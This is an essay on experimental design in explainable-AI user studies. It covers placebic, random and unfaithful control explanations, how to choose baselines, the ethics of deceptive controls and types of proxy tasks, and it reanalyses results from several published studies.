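Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of an app that recommends meals to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. She wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but would eat it if avoiding it affected the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as a request for age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten learned that the app used these details to calculate things like a minimum calorie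 intake, and also saw how certain the app was of a recommendation.

| People in each arm of ten who... | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Almost all of the gain in trust came from the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Eight of ten people said the placebic explanations made the algorithm more understandable, although the researchers had written them to convey nothing about it beyond what the scenario already implied. With ten people per arm, Eiband and colleagues sensibly described the results without testing them for significance. A split in the salad choices as uneven as 0 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

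The salad result has another weakness, because the placebic text was not quite empty. It told participants that they would "reach the best result" by following the recommendation, because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is filler, but the promise is a claim about the outcome, and it bears directly on the mother's condition for eating salad. All four people who chose salad in this arm said they wanted the best possible result for her, and they may simply have believed the promise.

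Eiband and colleagues proposed that future studies use a placebic explanation as a baseline, instead of or alongside a no-explanation arm. They argue that researchers can attribute an effect to the content of an explanation only if they include this baseline. They also repeat an earlier warning that companies might use empty explanations to soothe users.

### Does an empty explanation reliably raise trust?

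The results of later studies differ. Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, tested 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a platform that recommends mathematics exercises. The placebic explanation was that the platform's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The real explanation compared the pupil's level with the difficulty of the exercise and showed how many attempts other pupils had needed. Real explanations led to more trust than placebic ones or none on a score that combined several aspects of trust, but made no significant difference on a single question about trust.

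The placebic and no-explanation arms did not differ significantly on any measure, and the placebic arm had the lowest median ratings for the platform's competence and integrity. With 12 or 13 pupils per arm, Ooge and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect of being given any explanation at all, but they found no sign of an effect as large as the one in the nutrition app. Their real explanation also included a chart, so part of its advantage over the one-sentence placebic explanation may come from looking more elaborate.

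The earlier studies that Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) review in *Beyond Satisfaction* are just as mixed. Liu (2021) found that placebic explanations increased trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when they thought a machine had produced them. That fits the idea's origin in a face-to-face request. However, Pias and colleagues (2024) found that people agreed with an AI classifier considerably more often when given placebic explanations than when given none. By contrast, in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

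Researchers therefore have to measure the presence effect in each study, using an empty explanation that suits the one being tested, because they can't subtract a standard value from their results.

### When the verdict depends on the baseline

Shymanski and colleagues' own experiment is larger than the early ones and has an objective outcome. They recruited 189 people in the United States and put 63 in each of three arms. Participants had to choose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing their Social Security pension, given each one's earnings-based benefit, marital status and lifespan. The best age lies between 62 and 70, because waiting increases the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect it.

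In a practice round of ten scenarios, everyone learned the best filing ages after answering. People in two of the arms also saw a message from an "AI agent". For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic message was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, which the participant had just learned. The real message was that this person has a long lifespan and so should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new scenarios without messages and earned a bonus for accuracy.

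In this test, people were off by an average of 2.87 years with no explanation, 3.05 with placebic explanations and 2.52 with real ones. The p-values in the table are corrected for three comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in error (years) | p for error | p for bonus pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebic minus none (presence) | +0.18 | 0.467 | 0.845 |
| Real minus placebic (content) | −0.53 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
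| Real minus none (total) | −0.35 | 0.073 | 0.036 |

The real explanations led to lower error than the placebic ones, but not significantly lower error than no explanation. They led to higher bonus pay than both. Each year of error cost a quarter of the maximum bonus, so answers that were four and eight years out both earned nothing, although the second counts twice as much towards the average error. The p-values for the comparison with no explanation (0.073 for error and 0.036 for bonus pay) come from the same answers and fall just on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so they are better read as one moderately strong result than as a contradiction.

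The choice of baseline matters more, because each comparison measures something different. Comparison with the placebic arm tests whether people learned from the content of the explanations, and here they clearly did. But a pension service deciding whether to add explanations to its calculator needs the comparison with no explanation, since it has no reason to install empty ones. For that decision, the placebic comparison overstates the benefit, because a third of the 0.53-year advantage arises from the placebic arm doing worse than the arm with nothing to read. That gap may be due to chance, or reading useless text may have hurt performance, since participants had only seven and a half minutes for the practice round.

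The most reasonable estimate of the practical benefit is therefore 0.35 years, or 12% of the error without explanations. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.16 years, so the corrected 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.7 years to almost zero. The pension service therefore has fairly good evidence that the explanations help, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

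Shymanski and colleagues also report that the placebic and no-explanation arms performed equivalently. For error, they counted any difference below 0.5 years as negligible. This limit is too generous because it exceeds the 0.35 years by which real explanations reduced error compared with no explanation. By the same standard, the benefit the pension service hopes for would be negligible too.

### What satisfaction ratings picked up

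After the test, participants rated statements on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the agent did not differ significantly between real and placebic explanations (p = 0.843), and an equivalence test showed that the two groups' ratings were equivalent to within half a point (p = 0.048). A researcher who relied on this rating would have missed the clear difference in participants' test answers. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with chess puzzles, people also learned more from real explanations than from placebic ones.

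The ratings show a content effect close to zero, but they do not measure the presence effect, because the no-explanation arm received no explanations from the agent and so did not rate it. They therefore do not establish that empty explanations satisfy people. All three arms rated the practice round, where the placebic arm was not significantly more satisfied than the arm without explanations (p = 0.607). Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that it would be, and they acknowledge that the data do not support their prediction.

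The wording of the questions also matters. Two of the three statements about the agent were about enjoying it or enjoying working with it, and there is no obvious reason why a better explanation of pension rules would be more enjoyable. Three other statements were about whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios. On these, real explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than placebic ones, but the tests established neither a difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence (p = 0.416). Higher ratings of helpfulness also tended to go with lower error (correlation −0.32). Questions about understanding might therefore detect some of what a performance test detects, but showing this would probably take a larger study.

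### A placebo test with language models as readers

*Quality Without Usefulness*, by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, applies the placebo idea to explanations written by language models. According to its abstract, a placebic control shows that explanations raise readers' confidence because text is present, regardless of its content. The readers were also language models, and no people took part in the study.

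The explanations were for a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned its SHAP scores into short texts for lay readers. The same two models then acted as judges, instructed to answer as someone with a limited background in statistics. For each of 60 weeks, they estimated which of four ranges the forecast's error fell in and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the input data, the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's overall accuracy. In one condition they saw nothing else, in another they also saw the explanation for that week, and in the placebo condition they also saw an explanation for a different week.

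| | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 45.0% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Confidence, both judges | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Confidence, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.90 |
| Confidence, GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.00 |

Real explanations raised confidence significantly compared with no explanation (p = 0.002). The placebo's effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.051), and real explanations did not differ significantly from the placebo (p = 0.12). The researchers infer that content made no difference, but a non-significant result cannot show that. Average confidence was 0.09 points higher with the placebo than with no explanation and 0.14 points higher with real explanations, so content may account for the other 0.05. The experiment suggests that the presence of text contributes to confidence, but it leaves open whether content does too.

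The separate results for the two judges weaken the claim further, because the average describes neither judge well. For DeepSeek-R1, two thirds of the gain came from content. GPT-4o was no more confident with real explanations than without any, so there was no gain to attribute to presence or content. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same task and information, explanations raised confidence by a similar 0.11 points, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.62).

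Lukassen and colleagues ran an equivalence analysis for accuracy but not for confidence. They estimated how probable different sizes of the true effect were, and would have called real and placebo explanations practically equivalent if at least 95% of the probability had fallen within about five percentage points of zero. Only 43.1% did, so the experiment does not establish equivalence on either measure.

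The placebo is also a problem, because an explanation of another week still has content. Much of it is wrong for the week in question, which makes it closer to a random explanation than to a placebic one. Some of it is relevant to what the judges had to rate. The instructions for writing the explanations asked for a statement of how much confidence the forecast deserves, and the example in the paper includes an assurance that the prediction can reasonably be trusted. If such a text makes a judge more confident, the likeliest reason is its reassuring content.

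The paper's most worrying result comes from an experiment without a placebo. The researchers gave the forecasting model unrealistic consumption figures and asked the judges whether its predictions were reliable. The judges recognised 30% of these predictions as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one, a significant drop. The explanations described the model's distorted reasoning as though it made sense, which may have misled the judges. But any fluent paragraph might have had the same effect, and only a placebo group could have ruled that out.

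### How far language models can stand in for people

Language models are attractive as participants because they are cheap and don't tire. Lukassen and colleagues collected 2,730 judgements across five experiments, more than most studies with people could afford. But all of them came from two models, set to always give the same answer for the same input. More such judgements would show more precisely how these two models react across different weeks of electricity data, but would reveal very little about how readers differ. To study that, the researchers would need many more readers.

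This method is especially poorly suited to studying presence effects. Langer and colleagues attributed theirs to inattention, in which people who are busy or uninterested notice that a reason was given but don't examine it. A language model processes every word of its input and has no competing task. It may still respond to confident prose much as people do, because it learned from human writing, but testing that would require a direct comparison with people. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their findings behavioural analogues of human effects and ask for validation with people. They also cite earlier work in which language models reproduced human ratings of broad qualities but were less reliable at checking numbers, which is a large part of judging a forecast.

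Language models could be more useful in preparing a study. If a model predicts an AI's outputs better after reading a supposedly placebic text, the text probably contains information about how the AI behaves, and the researchers can rewrite it before they pay any participants.

### A rating gain without a placebic arm

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed each of 128 participants seven graphics that explain an AI's behaviour, such as a chart of SHAP scores or a heat map over a circuit board. Participants saw each graphic both alone and with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol that explained how to read it. Half of their ratings were therefore of graphics without a text, but none were of graphics with a placebic text, which looks like an explanation but explains nothing.

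With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were highly significant, and average understanding ratings rose for all seven graphics. In an earlier round with 63 other people and texts by the older GPT-4o, the two ratings rose by 0.43 and 0.30. People almost certainly feel they understand more when such a text is present.

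The 0.35-point gain is in perceived understanding, so participants may not have understood more. The data also don't show how much of the gain came from the text's content and how much from the presence of any text at all. If a placebic text of the same length had scored 3.65, nearly all of the gain would be due to content, whereas a score of 3.90 would mean that most of it was due to presence. The within-subjects design may add to a presence effect, because participants who see the same graphics with and without a text can guess which version the researchers expect them to prefer.

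Two details give some reason to suspect that the mere presence of a text played a part. The example text in the paper is about 200 words long and would take most people close to a minute to read, yet participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, which was not a significant difference. They may have read the text instead of studying the graphic, but many probably skimmed it. The gains were also no smaller with GPT-4o than with its much more capable successor, although the two rounds involved different people, and both models may have written well enough to help.

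Some of the content could also raise trust without improving understanding. The text about the circuit board includes a result from an earlier study, in which heat maps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to think well of heat maps, but it doesn't explain how this model works. The circuit board also had the largest gain in perceived understanding of any graphic, 0.53 points. A placebic arm alone would not separate the effect of this praise from the effect of an actual explanation. That would require another arm in which participants read the praise without the explanation.

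Truss and colleagues also argue that explanations raise trust by increasing understanding, because people whose rating of understanding rose more also tended to report a larger rise in trust. They concede that a text that merely sounds logical could create an illusion of understanding and produce the same pattern. In an experiment by Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), *Explaining the Unexplainable*, people trusted a system more when it explained its predictions, even though it made them at random and there was nothing to understand.

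A placebic arm would show whether the content of the generated texts affects people's ratings. The study would also need an objective test to show whether that content improves their understanding. For instance, participants could predict the model's output for a new case or pick out a false statement about the chart. The pension experiment shows why a study needs both, since real and placebic explanations left participants equally satisfied with the agent but led to different test results.

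### Writing an explanation that is actually empty

A good placebic explanation has the same length, layout and timing as the real one, and contains only what participants already know. Both requirements are hard to meet. The nutrition app's filler text included a promise of a better result, and the electricity explanations included assurances about forecasts that they did not describe. The pension messages avoided such claims by repeating the answer people had just seen, but the pension researchers note that a tautology or an off-topic remark might have had a different effect. To check that a result doesn't depend on one sentence, researchers could write several placebic versions and assign them at random.

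A single vacuous sentence can go unnoticed, but 200 words of vacuous text would probably strike most readers as odd, and the placebo arm would then measure irritation as well as the effect of being given an explanation. A long placebic explanation therefore needs true but useless material, such as a description of the data that all participants have already read.

A saliency map in the usual format can't be empty in the way that a sentence can, because highlighting any part of an image implies that this part mattered more than the rest. Researchers who want a control for saliency maps therefore usually have to give it some content, which they often choose at random.

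## Random, irrelevant and misleading explanations as controls

Researchers have built control explanations by choosing the content at random, borrowing explanations from other cases, making heat maps without using the model, and having a language model write convincing reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction. The literature tends to group these controls together. Ma puts random and non-informative explanations in a single category, and *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) calls randomly drawn importance scores a "placebo explanation". But the controls give people different information, so an explanation can outperform one control and do worse than another.

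### Five controls for one refused loan

Suppose a bank tests whether SHAP scores help its loan officers understand a model. It has at least five options for what to show a control group in place of the real scores.

| Control | What the officer sees | What stays the same | Rival account it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | Scores drawn by chance | Format, amount of detail | Any scores in this format would have helped |
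| Borrowed explanation | The real scores of another applicant | Format, typical content of the method | General facts about the model were enough |
| Scores computed without the model | High scores for this applicant's most unusual values | Format, link to this applicant | Pointing out what is conspicuous was enough |
| Irrelevant facts | True details, such as which branch received the application | Length, truth | Any accurate extra reading would have helped |
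| Plausible but unfaithful reasons | A fluent paragraph about low savings, which the model ignores | Fluency, persuasiveness | Sounding convincing was enough |

Random features are the easiest control to produce, but they can carry information. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, highlighted four words in each tweet to explain why a classifier had called it offensive or harmless. Some participants saw the words that mattered most to the classifier, and others saw words chosen at random. When the researchers ran their most accurate classifier on the four highlighted words alone, it reproduced its original output 98% of the time with the most important words and 74% with the random ones, where guessing would give 50%. Tweets are short, so a random selection often includes a word that matters. Because the random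 words also reveal part of the classifier's output, comparing a real explanation with them makes its content look less useful than it is.

An explanation borrowed from another case can reveal what the model generally relies on. *Quality Without Usefulness* used placebo texts that described a different week's electricity forecast. They had the usual style and length, but they could also show which factors mattered to the forecasting model in general. Similarly, if the credit score decides most loan refusals, another applicant's SHAP scores will probably rank it first too. Loan officers may therefore have learned a lot about the model from real scores that fail to beat this control, because the control contains much of the same information.

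Irrelevant facts seem harmless because they are true. However, once the bank lists the receiving branch under the heading "reasons for refusal", it makes a false claim about the model. (A later section describes what happened when researchers showed such explanations to professional fraud analysts.)

Plausible but unfaithful explanations are the hardest controls to build, because a sensible guess may be right. For example, a language model asked to justify a loan refusal will probably mention the applicant's credit score, which the loan model may have used. Researchers therefore have to check the explanation against the loan model, or pick a reason at random and have the language model argue for it.

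### Learning from heat maps, then predicting without them

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known experiment with a control computed without the model. It tested whether saliency maps teach people how an image classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's output for each, then predicted its output for seven new images. One group saw no maps, six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method, and a control group saw maps from a program that marks whatever stands out in an image, without access to the classifier.

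Participants saw no maps during the tests, which matters because a map can reveal the output directly. If a method coloured every "wolf" image red, participants could predict perfectly without understanding anything about the classifier. The five training images stayed on the screen during each test so that the result would depend less on memory.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 723 after screening. Each of the three datasets had eight groups of about 30 participants. In the first dataset, a classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves, and participants had to discover this. The second contained leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

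Colin and colleagues measure the value of an explanation by its Utility:

Utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A score above 1 means the explanations helped. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on huskies and wolves for three of the eight groups, including Grad-CAM, a widely used method for drawing saliency maps.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Utility |
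|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Control map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

For Grad-CAM, the ratios are 77.6/55.7 = 1.39, 85.7/66.2 = 1.29 and 84.1/62.9 = 1.34, which average 1.34. For the control map, they are 0.96, 0.92 and 0.98, which average 0.95. (The paper describes the overall score as an area under a curve, but the published figures match these plain averages.)

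People found the classifier's bias more successfully with Grad-CAM than with no explanation (p < 0.001), and Grad-CAM's advantage over the control map was even larger. The gain therefore can't be explained by a coloured overlay keeping people interested. Colin and colleagues included the control to test for this effect, and they point out that earlier experiments of this type lacked such a control.

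Results were less favourable on the other two datasets. On leaves, three of the six methods significantly beat no explanation, with Utility scores of 1.11 to 1.13. On foxes, none did, and the highest score was 1.00. Fel (2024), one of the researchers, concludes in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that saliency maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. *VisionLogic* (2025) reuses the design to test explanations based on visual concepts, keeping both the control arm and the no-explanation arm and lengthening the training to 5, 10 and then 15 images.

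### Is a wrong explanation worse than none?

Because the control group scored below the group without maps, Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation. The three datasets together give little support for this. These are average scores over the three tests:

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
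| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Utility of the control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The control group did worse on two datasets and slightly better on the third. Each group gave about 630 answers per dataset. Even if all the answers were independent, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of 2.4 to 2.8 points, so the 3-point deficit on huskies is about one standard error. Averaged over the three datasets, the control group was 1.8 points behind, with a standard error of at least 1.5.

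Colin and colleagues report no direct statistical comparison of the control with no explanation, and on foxes their overall statistical test showed no significant difference among the eight groups. Most of the control's deficit on foxes comes from the last test participants took, where the control group scored 48.5% and the group without maps scored 58.8%. In the first test, the control group did slightly better. Three of the real methods scored below the control's 0.94 on foxes, including Grad-CAM at 0.90, so if 0.94 were evidence that wrong explanations do harm, 0.90 would be evidence that Grad-CAM does too.

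The control maps could still have misled people in this design. Before the main experiment, everyone completed a practice session that taught them to infer a model's rules from highlighted regions, and the researchers excluded people who failed it. The control group then applied this lesson to maps that had nothing to do with the classifier. On huskies, a map of whatever stands out would often mark the animal, while the classifier was using the snow behind it. On leaves, it might well mark the edge or the veins, which the classifier seems to have used. That could explain why the control did no harm there, though chance could too. The researchers also removed people who failed attention checks during the main experiment. This may have hidden some of the harm, because useless maps may have made some people give up.

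### What it means to beat a bad explanation

If a control explanation misleads people, beating it may show only that a method does less harm. The pension experiment raised this problem for empty explanations, and the data from Colin and colleagues show how much it can matter for maps that ignore the model. On huskies, people with Grad-CAM scored 23.9 points higher than the control group, of which 20.9 points were a gain over no explanation and 3.0 were the control's deficit. On foxes, the best method, a simple one based on gradients, beat the control map by 3.9 points. Only 0.1 of those points was a gain over no explanation. A study without the no-explanation arm would have credited the method with a small benefit that came almost entirely from the poor performance of the control group. (On foxes, this gap could itself be chance.)

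Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found the same pattern with a clearer difference. Sixty students reviewed 40 pictures that an imaginary classifier had labelled as cats or dogs, with either 95% or 70% of the labels correct. One group saw red boxes around distinguishing features such as eyes and ears, another saw boxes around patches of fur or background, and a third saw no boxes. The students then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new pictures correctly, as a measure of how accurate they thought it was.

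Students who had seen the meaningless boxes thought the classifier less accurate than those who had seen the meaningful ones (p < 0.01), although both groups had seen the same share of correct labels. Estimates in the no-explanation group were close to those of the group with meaningful boxes and significantly higher than those of the group with meaningless ones (p < 0.001). Meaningless boxes therefore lowered students' opinion of the classifier, and there was no evidence that meaningful ones raised it. Without the no-explanation group, the difference between the other two could have looked like evidence that meaningful explanations make people think more highly of a system.

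Nourani and colleagues stress that an explanation can be meaningless to people and still be faithful to the model. For the husky classifier, for example, the faithful explanation would have been a box around the snow, which would have looked like one of the study's meaningless explanations. Nourani and colleagues drew all the boxes by hand for a classifier that did not exist, so neither the meaningful nor the meaningless explanations could be faithful. Their experiment therefore measures how people react to explanations that look wrong, and it can't show whether people benefit from faithful ones.

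If people do worse with random explanations than with no explanation, they must be reading the explanations and acting on them. People may have ignored the explanations if random ones don't change their performance.

### When the random group does too well

An arm with random explanations can also expose a flaw in the task. Dinu and colleagues showed 796 people pairs of bar charts with the feature importances of two models that predict Airbnb prices. Participants had to pick the model that would be more accurate in practice, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some saw charts from SHAP, some from one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso regression), and some saw bars of random length.

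| Bars from | 19 features | Eight more features added |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random bars alone should not have let people reach 60.2%. The likely reason is that the screen also showed each model's error on the listing. Always choosing the model with the lower error would have been right for five of the ten pairs in the first dataset and six of ten in the second, which matches the two scores almost exactly. Participants may have done this even though the instructions told them not to. Dinu and colleagues present this explanation as speculation that needs its own experiment, but the close match supports it.

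SHAP's lead on the larger feature set is 19.5 points over guessing and 9.3 points over the random arm. The smaller figure is a fairer estimate of what the bars contributed, and a comparison with guessing alone would have exaggerated SHAP's benefit.

A random control can't replace a no-explanation arm, however. Dinu and colleagues set out to test the assumption that any explanation is better than none, but no group in their experiment saw the models without an explanation. On the larger feature set, people shown ridge scores did 13.5 points worse than people shown random bars. The ridge scores may have misled people or distracted them from the displayed errors. A group that saw the errors without any bars would have shown how well people do with the errors alone.

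### Which claims need which arm

A study that compares real explanations, random explanations and no explanations can produce four patterns. In the table, "higher" means the study found a reliable difference, and "similar" means it did not.

| Real against none | Real against random | Likely reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The explanation has an effect, and its content matters | Grad-CAM on huskies |
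| Higher | Similar | Any explanation might do, or the random one carries information | Trust in the nutrition app, with an empty text as the control |
| Similar | Higher | The control did damage | Boxes on cats and dogs |
| Similar | Similar | No evidence of any effect | Heat maps for guessing ages |

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most were shown an AI's guess, and three groups also saw a saliency map. One group's map came from the AI itself, another's came from a second model that the researchers had trained to rely on the brightness of the background, and the third's came from a random process that placed blobs near the edge of the picture.

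| What participants saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the maps seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| AI's guess | 8.4 | |
| AI's guess and its real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| AI's guess and the second model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| AI's guess and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The AI's guess helped. Participants did 0.7 years better with the real map than with the random one. Compared with the guess alone, the real map improved results by 0.4 years and the random map worsened them by 0.3 years, but none of these differences was significant. The study was designed to detect differences of a full year, so it could have missed smaller ones.

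A claim that people do better when they see an explanation needs the no-explanation arm, as does a decision about whether to install one.

A study needs a control explanation to show that an explanation's content matters, and the right kind of control depends on which alternative it has to rule out. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compares visual, rule-based and written explanations with no explanation. We would see the result in its title even if only the presence of an explanation mattered, since presence is the one thing all three formats share. Adding a group that sees random explanations would distinguish the effect of content from the effect of presence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, compares explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation.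 Adding a group that sees the reasons for uncertainty about a different claim would be enough to show whether people use the specific reasons they are given.

Researchers usually want to claim that an explanation helps people because of what they learn from it about the model. To support that claim, a study needs both a random-explanation arm and a no-explanation arm. A study also needs both to show that wrong explanations do harm, but it then compares the two with each other, so real explanations are optional.

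Researchers can sometimes rule out an alternative cause without showing anyone a false explanation. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), some participants saw an AI's reasoning appear word by word while they made hiring decisions. Another group saw no reasoning and instead watched a loading animation for as long as the brief version of the reasoning took to appear. A difference between this group and the one that saw the brief version can't be due to a longer wait, but it could be due to having something to read.

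### When participants see through the control

Random explanations are supposed to differ from real ones only in content, but participants may realise that something is wrong. Some people who saw random maps in Chu and colleagues' experiment noticed. One wrote that the model seemed to be "picking inaccurate locations" and gave its guess little weight. Another thought the model recognised faces poorly but accepted its guesses because "the ages sound mostly correct". The random maps mostly marked the background, but their average rating was still above the middle of the scale.

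People who ignore a strange explanation behave like the no-explanation group. People who conclude that the AI is broken may reject good advice, and people who notice nothing may be misled. The average for the random arm mixes all three reactions, so a score close to that of the no-explanation group could mean that nobody was affected or that opposite effects cancelled out.

A misleading explanation is harder to recognize in fluent text than in a misplaced heat map. In the Eurovision experiment, Spillner and colleagues asked 80 people to judge from the lyrics and a short clip whether each of ten old songs had come first or last. Participants then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half of them also read an explanation by ChatGPT for each prediction. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most,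 and asked it to explain why. In an earlier attempt without the random line, ChatGPT had often given reasons that a real model might have used.

Some of the texts praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations pointed out this mismatch. Ten called them plausible to some degree and two called them implausible. Five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information, and one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other.

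The explanations seem to have had little effect on decisions. Seven of the 40 people who read them switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw no explanations, and the average rate of switching was 8% in both groups. By chance, the group with explanations had been more accurate before seeing any AI output (70% against 63%), so it had less reason to switch. Self-reported trust was slightly higher with explanations, but only 31 people answered that questionnaire. No group received faithful explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have told them apart from the invented ones. Spillner and colleagues planned that comparison as their next step.

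Questionnaires may also miss reactions that affect behaviour. With the most accurate classifier in Papenmeier and colleagues' study, people reported the same average trust whether the highlighted words were faithful or random. But when the classifier was wrong and their own first answer had been right, 36% of those with faithful highlights switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those with random highlights and 6% of those with none. These figures are rough, because each group had only about 30 people and each person had only one chance to make this mistake. They suggest that faithful explanations can increase overreliance, and that people followed random ones less often without reporting less trust.

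Excluding participants who noticed that a control explanation was nonsense would undo the random assignment, because the people who notice are probably more attentive than average, and researchers can't identify and remove their counterparts from the other arms. A better approach is to keep everyone and ask all groups, after the main task, whether the explanations seemed related to the AI's output. Asking during the task can change how participants treat the explanations. Nourani and colleagues asked students after every picture how well the boxes explained the label, which ensured that they looked at the boxes but also encouraged them to find fault.

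Participants can sometimes recognize a control explanation because of an avoidable flaw. For example, an explanation taken from another loan applicant's case may mention an income that differs from the one on the screen. Researchers can reduce this risk by using an explanation from a similar case, but it is then more likely to be partly right.

### The ethics of showing nonsense

A random explanation usually involves deception, because participants believe that it describes the AI. Some studies of explanations rely on having no deception. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* mentions the lack of deception when explaining why the study did not need ethics board review. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations in smart homes, researchers reminded the 17 participants before each scene that all the explanations were factually correct, which they could not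 honestly have said if the study had included a random arm.

Colin and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board, and participants read a consent form that described the aim and procedure. In their ethics statement, Spillner and colleagues write only that there are no ethical issues. That is too brief for an experiment in which they attributed invented reasons to an AI and calculated its supposed predictions from the participants' own answers, although a wrong belief about a song contest carries very little risk.

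The risk grows when participants might apply what they wrongly learned to their work. A loan officer who spends an hour with random scores could form wrong ideas about which applicants default. Researchers can limit this by using closed cases, so that no applicant is affected, and by telling participants afterwards which explanations were false. They can also warn everyone in advance that some explanations may have nothing to do with the AI. Warning them is more honest, but it changes what the study measures, because participants who get real explanations will then be more suspicious of them than they would be at work.

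## Kinds of proxy task and what each one measures

A person can succeed at one proxy task about a model and fail at another.

### Six tasks for one loan model

Consider a loan model with three inputs: income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and years in work. It calculates

score = income − 2 × debt + years in work

and approves anyone who scores at least 20. The application form also asks for marital status, which the model never receives. Maria earns 30, owes 8 and has worked for 4 years. She scores 30 − 16 + 4 = 18, so the model refuses her. Participants don't see the formula, only past applications with the model's outputs and perhaps explanations.

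| Task | Example | What participants need to know | Real use it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Someone earns 40, owes 12 and has worked for 3 years. Will the model approve? (No, the score is 19) | How the inputs combine, and the cut-off | Telling a customer whether to apply |
| Relative simulation | Who scores higher, Maria or someone who earns 26, owes 4 and has worked for 1 year? (The other person, with 19) | How the inputs trade off, but not the cut-off | Guessing who comes first when loans are scarce |
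| Counterfactual simulation | Would the model approve Maria if she owed 6? (Yes, with 22) | What a given change does to a known case | Advising her whether to pay off a debt first |
| Manipulating an input | What could Maria change to get the loan? (Owe 7, or work two more years) | Which changes help, and how large they must be | Planning a second application |
| Naming the features used | Which fields on the form does the model use? (All but marital status) | Which inputs count, but not how | Auditing a model for forbidden inputs |
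| Predicting failure | Maria has large savings. Is the refusal a mistake? (Probably) | What the model misses, and who repays loans | Deciding when to overrule the model |

Rong and colleagues describe all of these tasks except the table's version of counterfactual simulation. They use "counterfactual simulation" for the task in which participants find a change to the input themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave participants an edited input and asked them to predict the model's output, which is easier to do on a large scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses the term this way.

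An auditor who can name all three inputs may not know where the cut-off is. A participant who has worked out the whole formula can answer all of the first five questions correctly, but needs to know something about lending to spot the model's mistakes.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that researchers should choose the task to suit the intended use. People who make decisions with an AI's help need to know when not to rely on it, but simulation tests don't measure whether an explanation conveys the AI's uncertainty. The loan model refuses both Maria, with 18 points, and an applicant with 2 points. Someone who predicts both refusals gets full marks on forward simulation, even if they can't tell which one was close. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people directly whether a prediction is uncertain.

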